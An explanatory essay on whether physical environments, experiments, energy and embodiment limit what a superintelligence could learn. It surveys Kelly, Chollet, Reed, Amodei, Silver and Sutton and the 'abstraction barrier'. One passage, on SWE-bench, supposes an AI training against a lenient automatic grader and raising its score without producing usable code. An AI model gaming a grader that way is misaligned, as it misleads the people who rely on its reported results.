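# Physical limits on superintelligence: environments, energy and embodied experience

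## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an artificial system, not yet built, that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly every task. Most writing on the subject is about when one might arrive and whether people could control it. A narrower question is whether the surroundings such systems would have to work in limit what they could learn and become. Every computer takes up room, draws power and gives off heat, and it learns about events elsewhere only through instruments that take time to work. If these facts do set a limit, a further question is whether a whole society of superintelligent systems could extend it by building virtual worlds, running experiments or capturing more energy. Computer scientists, physicists, philosophers and novelists have given conflicting answers.

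### Two sealed data centres

Suppose engineers build two data centres with the same hardware and the same superintelligent software. They load the rules of chess into one, and into the other everything ever published on chemistry and medicine, together with the structure of a molecule that no one has yet taken. Then they seal both, so that electricity comes in and answers go out, but no new information enters. They ask the first system for the strongest chess it can play, and the second what the molecule will do in the human body.

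The chess system has everything it needs, because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. It can therefore play against copies of itself and score every game without help. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, learned chess through this method, called self-play. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond the human level, describes the training loop. Neural networks suggest promising moves and estimate which side is winning. A search uses those suggestions to look ahead and finds better moves than the networks would have picked alone. Training the networks on the search results then gives the next search better suggestions to start from. Many repetitions of this loop took AlphaZero to superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

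The drug system can also compare the molecule with thousands of known ones, work out which proteins it probably binds to and discard many possibilities. But if the molecule breaks down into something that harms the liver in one patient out of five thousand, by a route nobody has recorded, the system may miss it because the medical literature, unlike the rules of chess, is incomplete. Genewein and colleagues include biological organisms, the weather, economies and societies among the systems that may be too hard to simulate with the necessary precision. When a system can't be simulated well enough, somebody has to run the experiment in real time.

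A line of probability theory shows what the sealed drug system is missing. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the drug is safe, H₂ the hypothesis that it damages the liver, and D all the data in the building. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If both hypotheses give the existing records the same probability, the first factor on the right equals 1 and the records don't change the odds. By thinking more, a reasoner may still find that the two hypotheses predicted different records after all, or that one of them was less plausible from the start than it looked, but thinking cannot add anything to D. How often D would already be enough for a very capable reasoner is disputed, and a good part of the disagreement over superintelligence and the physical world is about this question.

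### Good's argument and a modern definition

The idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence is usually traced to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

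The argument goes from one design to a better one and omits the steps of manufacturing and testing each new machine. One modern version, the software intelligence explosion, avoids part of this difficulty because AI systems accelerate progress by improving AI software, without new chips. Genewein and colleagues point out that even then, digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and factories would still have to make better chips.

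Their definition of superintelligence is also more exact than Good's. It requires a system to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks, which rules out programs such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go. For comparison, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group in a tenth of the time or less. The date matters because better tools make people more capable, and a group free to invent anything could in principle build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

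This standard compares a system with human beings, so a system could easily meet it and still be very far from any limit set by physics.

A society of superintelligences means many such systems that interact, specialise, compete and share what they learn. Because they are software, an operator can copy a system together with its memories, pause it, or pass one copy's experience on to all the others, which no human society has been able to do. Genewein and colleagues can imagine either a huge collective of near-identical members or a market of very different specialists, and do not claim to know which would come about. In either case, the society would have a physical environment, the part of the world its members can sense and act on, including instruments and laboratories. In the sealed drug centre, that environment contains almost nothing.

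### Knowledge, speed and computation

People who say that the physical world limits superintelligence may mean limits on what a system can know, how fast it can learn it, or how much computation it can run.

The sealed drug centre is limited by knowledge, because waiting will not supply the missing facts. If the engineers unseal it and let it order a clinical trial, it is limited by speed instead. If the liver damage takes two years to appear, the trial takes at least two years, even if the system runs ten thousand trials side by side. Parallel trials do let the system investigate ten thousand questions at once, and it may find an early warning sign in the blood that shortens the next trial. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person can do as much thinking in a day as a person could in 2,700 years. It could use that time to plan a good experiment, but it would still have to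 wait for the result.

The chess centre has neither of these problems. Its information is complete and it doesn't have to wait for anything outside the building, so computation is its only limit. Perfect play would require searching the entire tree of possible games, which is too large even for very advanced computers. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence will not be able to play provably perfect chess.

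An argument about one of these limits does not carry over to the others. Slow experiments are a reason to expect some knowledge to come late, but not to think it will never come. Similarly, a huge supply of computation does not show that computation can settle a particular question.

### Ways of enlarging a world

"Expanding its own world" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that a society of superintelligences builds virtual worlds, builds instruments and laboratories, or captures more matter and energy. Virtual worlds are environments that exist only as computation, such as games, simulations, or learned world models (neural networks trained to predict what will happen next).

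A virtual world turns computation into experience, so where a good enough simulator exists, more computing power yields more practice almost automatically. That experience is limited to what follows from the simulator's rules. If the code leaves out a liver enzyme, simulating a billion patients will not reveal it. Simulations can still teach something new, because simple rules can have consequences that nobody has worked out. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert commentators, even though Go players already knew the rules.

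Instruments and laboratories bring in facts from outside. A new kind of microscope may reveal something the society couldn't observe before, which extends what it can know, while a hundred more laboratories of the existing kind let it answer more questions at a time. More matter and energy mainly provide more computation, although a society could also use them for laboratories. All of this takes time, because somebody or something has to build the instruments, laboratories and power stations.

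### Orders of magnitude, samples and two kinds of free energy

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. Forecasts of effective compute often use this unit. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a company keeps the same chips but finds a way to train the same model with a third of the calculations, its effective compute triples.

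Genewein and colleagues estimate the current growth rate of effective compute from three trends. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They call the estimate conservative and stress that each factor is uncertain. They also leave open whether capabilities would grow in proportion to computation or far more slowly.

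One of their examples starts from economists' estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a little over a year of growth in effective compute would be enough to run 18 times as many of them at the same cost. But this covers only the thinking, and the AI systems would still have to run experiments. Whether more compute helps with those depends on the field.

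Sample efficiency describes how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one program needs a thousand games to learn to play chess well and another needs a million, the first is a thousand times more sample-efficient. In the chess centre, the less efficient program uses some extra electricity. In a drug trial, each sample is a patient, so the difference may determine whether the trial is feasible.

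Solomonoff induction is a mathematical scheme for prediction that serves as a theoretical best case. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives exponentially more weight to shorter ones. Averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more, it makes the fewest mistakes of any predictor. Computers can only approximate it. It is useful here as a bound because even this ideal learner starts out uncertain and needs observations to find out which possible world it is in.

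"Free energy" has two meanings, and both come up in arguments about superintelligence. In thermodynamics, it is energy that can do work. For a system held at a constant temperature, the formula is F = U − TS, where U is the system's internal energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, roughly a measure of how dispersed the energy is. The sea contains an enormous amount of heat, but a ship cannot run its engines on that heat when everything around the ship is at the same temperature. Sunlight is rich in free energy because it comes from a surface much hotter than the planet it reaches. From here on, "free energy" has the thermodynamic meaning unless it follows the word "variational".

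Variational free energy belongs to the theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and measures how badly a system's internal model fits what it senses:

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

Here o is what the system senses, s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, and q(s) is the system's current belief about that state. The first term is large when the observation is improbable under the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the system's belief and the best belief its model would allow. For example, someone who comes down a dark staircase expecting one more step than there is gets a jolt from the mismatch, and can reduce it by changing the belief or by feeling for the floor before moving. Variational and thermodynamic free energy share a name because they have a similar mathematical form, but variational free energy is a quantity of information,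 not fuel. The drug centre could therefore have ample electricity and still have a poor model of the liver.

### What the known limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limit. The last column here roughly sorts these by what is limited, which the paper does not do.

| Limit | What it covers | Bears mainly on |
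|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; the least energy needed to erase information; the maximum speed of computation; the most information that a finite space with finite energy can hold | Computation |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace, and the running time of large simulations | Speed of learning |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that are logically possible but that nobody could build with finite space and energy; the time and resources that building takes | Speed of learning, and what a society can build |
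| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision, which restrict prediction and control | Knowledge |
| Complexity | Problems whose solution takes impractical amounts of computation in the worst case | Computation |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and the halting problem: no general procedure can tell whether any given program will ever stop | Knowledge |

The list is solid but, as its compilers admit, unhelpful, because it does not readily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. In chess, for example, perfect play has been proved out of reach, but programs still play superbly and beat people by using shortcuts and approximations that need a tiny fraction of the computation. A useful negative result would have to identify problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and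 theory has much less to offer there.

Genewein and colleagues suspect a more fundamental difficulty, which they compare with compressing a file when some loss of detail is acceptable. No general method can predict how good a description of a given length can be without running all the programs up to that length. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, so the same obstacle applies to working out in advance how well an intelligent system could approximate the answer to a hard problem. For many problems, it may be impossible to tell whether a good shortcut exists until someone finds one.

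This leaves room for disagreement, and there are five main views. One is that a system can learn about the physical world only as fast as physical experiments allow, however fast it thinks. Another is that new concepts require a body, or at least direct contact with physical reality, and that without it systems trained on human ideas will meet an "abstraction barrier" and only recombine what people have already thought of. Others reply that a little observation can teach a great deal, because human beings extract only a small part of the information in their evidence. Some expect a society of superintelligences to build its own world inside computers and to need the physical one mainly as a source of more computing power. Others think that energy sets the ceiling and that the bound that ultimately matters is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a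 given temperature.

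## The view that learning keeps the pace of the physical world

A computer can think as fast as its chips allow, but cells divide, patients recover and customers decide at their own pace. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence would learn about the physical world only as fast as its experiments produced results. Most of them expect AI to speed up science a good deal, but doubt that it could do so in days or weeks from inside a data centre. They disagree about how much waiting would remain once the AI could reason very well.

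### Thinkism

In the 2000s, some believers in a technological singularity (a point at which self-improving machines make progress too fast for people to follow) had a scenario for its first days. A smarter-than-human AI would absorb the internet's spare computing power within hours and work out how proteins fold in a few hours more. It would then email orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later have the parts for a tiny device that could build better devices. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2008) replied in *Thinkism* that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

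Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main counterexamples are ageing and cancer. He argues that reading everything published about cells would not be enough to deduce how they age, because some of the measurements needed don't exist yet. Making them takes days, months or years, since nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. He grants that a machine could become smarter than people, and that it would speed up research and generate questions no human would think of.

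Part of the scenario has since come true, and the result supports both sides. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins far faster than a laboratory can measure them. But it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out.

Kelly argued in 2008 that simulations would not remove the wait, because researchers have to check them against the real process, which takes just as long as ever. Kelly (2017) added that a model can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. This is persuasive about complete copies, but many questions don't need one. Astronomers can compute a century of Jupiter's motion in moments because the molecules inside the planet make almost no difference to its orbit. It is much harder to tell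 which details of a living cell are safe to omit, and finding out usually takes experiments.

### Why Chollet expects new bottlenecks

In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is implausible. It challenged a line of reasoning begun by I. J. Good, in which each machine designs a better one. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says that intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment together, and is not a property of the brain alone in the way that height is a property of a building. If only the brain improves, something else soon limits the system. On this view, Einstein achieved what he did because he met a great problem at the right time, and many people of similar ability may never meet one.

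The example shows that ability is not enough, although a society of superintelligences would have an advantage over human society. It could waste far less talent by copying its best members and setting them to work on every open problem at once. The copies would still need instruments and experiments.

Chollet draws his evidence from the history of science, which improves itself because discoveries lead to tools such as computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he argues that scientific output has nevertheless grown only linearly, while the number of researchers and their spending have grown exponentially. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries from roughly the last 100 to 150 years. The ratings stayed roughly flat over time in physics, biology and medicine.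 Chollet attributes this to researchers making the easy discoveries first, and to later researchers having more to read, more colleagues to coordinate with and more expensive equipment to buy.

Even if the pattern is real, linear progress could be much faster than it is now. Suppose that each doubling of research effort yields one equal step of progress, and that human effort doubles every twenty years, so science takes one step in that time. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is 3.3 doublings. If research effort grew at that rate, science would take about 66 steps in twenty years. Progress would still be linear, as Chollet expects, but 66 times as fast. The calculation is only an illustration, because laboratories and clinical trials would not multiply as quickly as computation.

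Chollet also suggests that society adjusts its spending on science to keep up the pace it has come to expect. If so, the flat line partly reflects a choice and is weaker evidence for a law of nature. He says he is questioning a popular story and has not proved anything.

His essay also relied on the No Free Lunch theorem, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected sharply to that use of it. The theorem concerns random instances of an optimisation problem, on which no method does better than brute-force search. Scientific problems are full of regularities that a good reasoner can exploit, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a ceiling. The argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on the theorem. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar case without it, arguing that as companies put more AI agents to work on building better AI, more of the effort goes into repetition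 and friction.

More recently, Chollet has described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares making a system more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is round enough. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes the remark and calls it mostly wrong. A bound is plausible, since even Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor, needs observations. If people were already close to the bound, a superintelligence could learn little more from an experiment than they do, but Chollet's description does not establish how close they are.

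### Practice, data and markets

Kelly and Chollet wrote before large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, bases a new version of the argument on how companies train these models. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that a data centre full of automated researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would then quickly become superintelligent at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

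Reed starts from the claim that skill needs practice. Language models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet they are nowhere near able to work as lawyers and sometimes lose at noughts and crosses. To Reed, this unevenness suggests that models become good at what they have been able to practise. He also points to Mechanize, a company that builds environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. The company says each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes a single failure that somebody noticed in a leading model. If practice at one task carried over easily to others, AI companies would have less need to fix failures one at a time. This is an empirical claim about current training methods, and Reed acknowledges that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises.

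Reed says that for most tasks, AI models have nothing to practise on. Nearly all writing about negotiation, for example, is description or advice, and very little records each step of a negotiation and its outcome. Training a model on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. Computer code is the main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, developing AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, even with today's talent and chips. He thinks most other kinds of work are in that position now. He doubts, for instance, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

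This too is an empirical claim, and partly a guess. It fits Peter McIntyre's account in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. His company builds training environments for AI developers. To train models to resist malicious instructions, he needs experts in attacking them, and he can hire only so many.

The usual answer is that future systems will learn more from less data. Reed replies that better sample efficiency is useless where the relevant data do not exist, because there is nothing to learn from. This is correct in principle, and it matches the sealed drug centre, where records that fit two hypotheses equally well give no basis for choosing between them. But it applies only if there are no relevant data at all. Someone negotiating with a militia for the first time has usually bargained over a salary, argued with relatives and read some history. How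 much that helps depends on how well skills transfer between tasks, so this step of Reed's argument depends on the empirical claim about practice.

One difficulty with simulating the missing experience in a data centre is knowing whether the simulated practice has worked. Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A system that trained itself against such a grader could keep raising its score without writing more usable code. The finding shows that graders need correcting by people or events outside the data centre, but not how often. A few hundred verdicts from maintainers might improve a grader considerably.

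The other difficulty is meant to hold for any simulator, however intelligent. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could not run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and comes together only as they buy and sell. Reed, who notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier, applies it to a simulator in a data centre. In his view, nobody can look up how many people will buy a new product at a given price, because that information doesn't exist until they choose, and the customers themselves may not know until they see the product. He compares this with playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans for weeks, but within five minutes the other players have done something he hadn't planned for.

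Reed calls this his more speculative argument, and he overstates it. Tomorrow's weather does not exist yet either, but forecasters predict it fairly well. How much of people's future behaviour a simulator could infer from their past behaviour is again an empirical question. The argument also applies only where other people's choices decide the outcome, as in business, politics and war. A molecule's effect on a liver does not depend on anyone's preferences, so Hayek does not support Reed's case about drug research, which has to rest on the claim that data are missing.

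Reed concludes that AI systems will become superintelligent in most fields only after companies have deployed them throughout the economy and collected the results. An AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy by building factories and putting cameras on the workers, but that would be slow and very expensive. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, months of recording would be only a start. The first attempt to use the data would fail, and small delays of this kind could add several years to an intelligence explosion.

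A machine might not need the data in advance if it could learn on the job, as a capable person does. Automated researchers could try to design a suitable learning method before any system was deployed outside the data centre. Reed answers that they would need a wide range of real problems to tell which of two methods was better. He grants that AI companies have some in-house, mainly in coding, with a little in law and marketing. It is unknown whether these are varied enough. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

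### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, accept much of this premise and are enthusiastic about it. They agree that human data will not take AI much further. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they propose letting agents learn continually from their own actions, which would produce data that improve as the agents do. Eventually there would be far more of this data than everything people have written.

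Unlike today's chatbots, such agents would learn over long periods instead of in short conversations, and they would act on the world directly. Their rewards would come from measured results, whereas those of current systems often depend on a person's opinion of an answer. They would also plan and reason from their own experience. Silver and Sutton expect these agents to develop remarkable new abilities.

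Their example of the start of this era is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, it learned through continual interaction with a formal proving system, software that checks every step of a proof. AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can go beyond human examples by learning from experience. But a proof checker returns results at computer speed, so this kind of mathematics resembles the sealed chess centre. An agent that ran a greenhouse and learned from the harvest would have to wait a season for each result, even if it also received data from many other greenhouses.

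Silver and Sutton therefore agree with Reed about where new ability has to come from. They are more hopeful because they emphasise how much experience agents could gather, while he emphasises the resources and time needed to gather it.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and that of people who believe in an overnight singularity. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The system has no body, but it can order materials and direct laboratories. He thinks it would add more than a little to what people can do, but would not transform the world in days.

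To judge how much it would add, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence is worth little when something else is in short supply, and he lists five things that might be:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones. A cure for cancer may therefore take some minimum time that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
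- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone rule out some shortcuts.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for every bit erased.

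Kelly had claimed that particle physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a collider. Amodei, more cautiously, doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the existing data, but thinks they might build the next accelerator sooner. He expects the same in other fields. The other factors limit what intelligence can achieve in the short run, but he regards only physical laws as absolute limits. Over time, intelligence can be used to get around many of the others, for example by developing a test on cells in a dish to replace one on live animals.

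His forecast for biology depends on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing or a better microscope, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks the rate of such discoveries could rise at least tenfold with many more talented researchers. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes his prediction that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

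He has several reasons for thinking talent is the scarce ingredient. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, and many of the projects were small and unfashionable. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. In the 1980s, biologists first noticed the repeated stretches of bacterial DNA behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but they took about another 25 years to see that they could use the system to edit genes in general.

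CRISPR suggests that some discoveries are delayed by the lack of an idea, but part of the delay in this case was due to a lack of data. Experiments did not show that the repeats belong to an immune system until 2007. CRISPR was also picked with hindsight, and we can't infer from it how many similar discoveries are left. Repeated success may be partly due to the money and equipment that follow a first success. And any treatment based on a new technique still has to be tested on patients.

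Reed lists Amodei among those who expect other abilities to follow almost automatically from automated AI research, but their views are closer than that suggests. Reed mainly criticises the idea of an isolated data centre, whereas Amodei's virtual biologists run real experiments from the start and wait for the results.

### What faster thinking saves

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole task gains when only part of it becomes faster:

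speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose thinking takes up 30% of a ten-year research project and experiments take up the rest, with no overlap. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, p/s falls to zero and the speed-up is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so the project still takes seven years. If thinking becomes only ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years, so any further speed-up in thinking saves less than four months.

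This is the argument from experience at its most exact, but the formula takes for granted that the experiments stay the same. A better thinker might see that two of them would answer the same question, or that old data had already answered it. Let e be the factor by which better planning reduces the time spent on experiments. The formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/e + p/s)

Suppose the seven years consist of fourteen experiments of six months each, one after another.

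| Thinking | Experiments needed | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 14 | 10 years | 1 |
| Ten times faster | 14 | 7.3 years | 1.4 |
| Instant | 14 | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Ten times faster | 4 | 2.3 years | 4.3 |
| Instant | 2 | 1 year | 10 |

A system that thinks ten times faster and needs four experiments finishes long before one that thinks instantly and needs all fourteen. The quality of the thinking matters much more here than its speed. But for this project to go ten times faster, even a system that thinks instantly would have to need only two of the fourteen experiments. Shorter experiments would have the same effect as fewer, which is one reason people are interested in automated laboratories.

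No general rule gives the value of e, which probably varies a great deal between fields. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the seven years as fixed, but it gives no reason to expect two experiments instead of ten.

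Amdahl's law also describes a single project, while Amodei's forecast concerns a whole field. He thinks most of the major discoveries are independent, so a society with enough laboratories could work on them at the same time. Extra laboratories help less when one discovery has to come before another. Three such discoveries in sequence, each with seven years of experiments, would take 21 years.

Transformer gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, and reports that both sides of the dispute over data mostly accept delays of this sort. An early warning sign would shorten the wait only after researchers had established that it predicts how long people live.

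## The view that new concepts need a body

Tom Reed's argument concerned missing data, so on his account an AI system with enough records of real negotiations could learn to negotiate. Other writers think a system could read everything people have ever written and still never form a new concept, because concepts arise only in something that senses the world, acts on it and has something at stake. If they are right, neither more text nor more chips would remove this limit on what a system can know.

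A concept here is a basic idea that people use to state theories, such as force, gene or electric field. Medieval scholars knew about weight, but Newton needed a separate concept, mass, which stays the same when a stone goes from the Earth to the Moon. On this view, machines trained on human writing can rearrange such concepts but cannot add new ones.

### Dreyfus, Brooks and Harnad

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day, which applied explicit rules to symbols. He argued that nobody could write down enough rules, because people handle ordinary situations with know-how that comes from having a body, needs and a place in a culture. Whether something is a chair, for instance, depends on how knees bend and on people getting tired. He was largely right about the rules. But neural networks without bodies have since learned to recognise chairs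 from photographs, although they relied on labels written by people, who do have bodies.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a related view through engineering. Many robots of the early 1980s were very slow because they built a detailed internal map before each move. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors in simple layers with no central map, and his six-legged robot Genghis could walk over rough ground. As he put it, the world is its own best model. His approach required only working sensors and motors in a real environment, which engineers can supply.

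In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the "symbol grounding problem", the question of how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed tying a basic set of words to perception and building the rest from them, so that most concepts could be learned through language. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from one sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise a zebra at first sight.

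### Lerchner's abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has turned this tradition into a claim about the limits of AI. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) starts from the premise that computation is a description of a physical process and not a part of physics. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, so somebody has to decide that voltages above a certain level count as 1 and those below it as 0. Lerchner calls whoever does this the "mapmaker" and holds that it must be a being with experiences. His main conclusion about consciousness is that software can simulate experience but cannot have any.

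Some philosophers reply that a device's physical mechanism determines what it computes, regardless of the observer. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against them, arguing that two machines built from different materials can run "the same" computation only if someone ignores the differences between them. Considering mechanism reduces how many machines count as the same, but a mapmaker still has to decide which ones do.

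Genewein and colleagues apply the idea to scientific discovery through the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. Language models did not have to discover force or causality, because people had already extracted those concepts from the world over thousands of years and written them down. If the barrier is real, AI systems may be passing tests so quickly because the answers lie within what people already know and can check, and the systems' superhuman performance may come only from speed and memory. They treat this as an open question.

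They pair it with the embodied bottleneck, the claim that new concepts must be tested against physical reality, at the speed of physical processes. This claim is close to what Kelly and Amodei argue, and it could be true even if there is no abstraction barrier.

The doubtful step is the one from consciousness to discovery. Suppose a neural network sorts the light from a million stars into groups, and one group turns out to come from a kind of star that nobody had noticed. Engineers decided which voltages count as 1, but that decision did not determine the groups. Science has gained a concept, whether the network itself has that concept or only the astronomers do.

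### Models that stop in the past

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern language model on as much text as usual, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but the model's failure would be hard to interpret because it could result from a lack of data rather than the lack of a body. People with bodies started from the same texts and took more than two centuries to reach general relativity, using many new instruments along the way. The old texts lack the measurements of light and of Mercury's orbit that later helped support the theory, so they give a reader little reason to prefer it to countless alternatives.

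Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a more pointed version of this argument by the writer Adam Mastroianni. He argues that a brilliant AI in ancient Greece, asked how to land on the Moon, would reply that the Moon is a god. Yet the philosopher Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the Moon was made of earth, so a good reasoner with access to all Greek writing would have had some basis for a better answer.

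A fairer test would use a cutoff date by which most of the evidence was available. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on AI and "Einstein-style" breakthroughs, reports that Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed such a test in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity. Einstein did so by 1915, so the task was possible for someone. But he had already published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent in 1907, so the training data would contain the most original step.

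The nearest attempt so far is much smaller. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called GPT-1900, or Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, he trained it first on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on physics texts. He then used reinforcement learning to train it to explain results that 19th-century physics could not, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift.

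The model mostly failed. 张 reports that it once suggested light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the thought and usually imitated the phrasing of old books. Even the good answer is somewhat weaker evidence because Hla had chosen the anomalies, and deciding which anomaly matters is much of a physicist's work. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version, also notes that the standard base model's training text included some material from after 1900.

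Leaks of this kind are hard to prevent. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter talkie, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a book from 1925 may carry a preface from 1960, and that facts about the Second World War and the United Nations got through the filter. 张 adds that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old print also causes problems. In one comparison, training on ordinary scanned text gave only 30% of the performance that the same computation achieved with human-transcribed text.

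These models are also much weaker than the one in the thought experiment. Meta's Llama 3.1, a modern model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 700 times as many as GPT-1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well such models predict text, measured in the bits needed to encode each byte (fewer is better). For text from before their own cut-off dates, Llama needs 0.86 bits, talkie 1.14 and GPT-1900 1.46. All three need about 40% more for later text. At least on this measure, the historical models decline proportionally no more than the modern one on later text, but they are worse at predicting text from before their cut-offs. Their failure at physics is weak evidence for an abstraction barrier, because a small model trained on little text would probably fail anyway.

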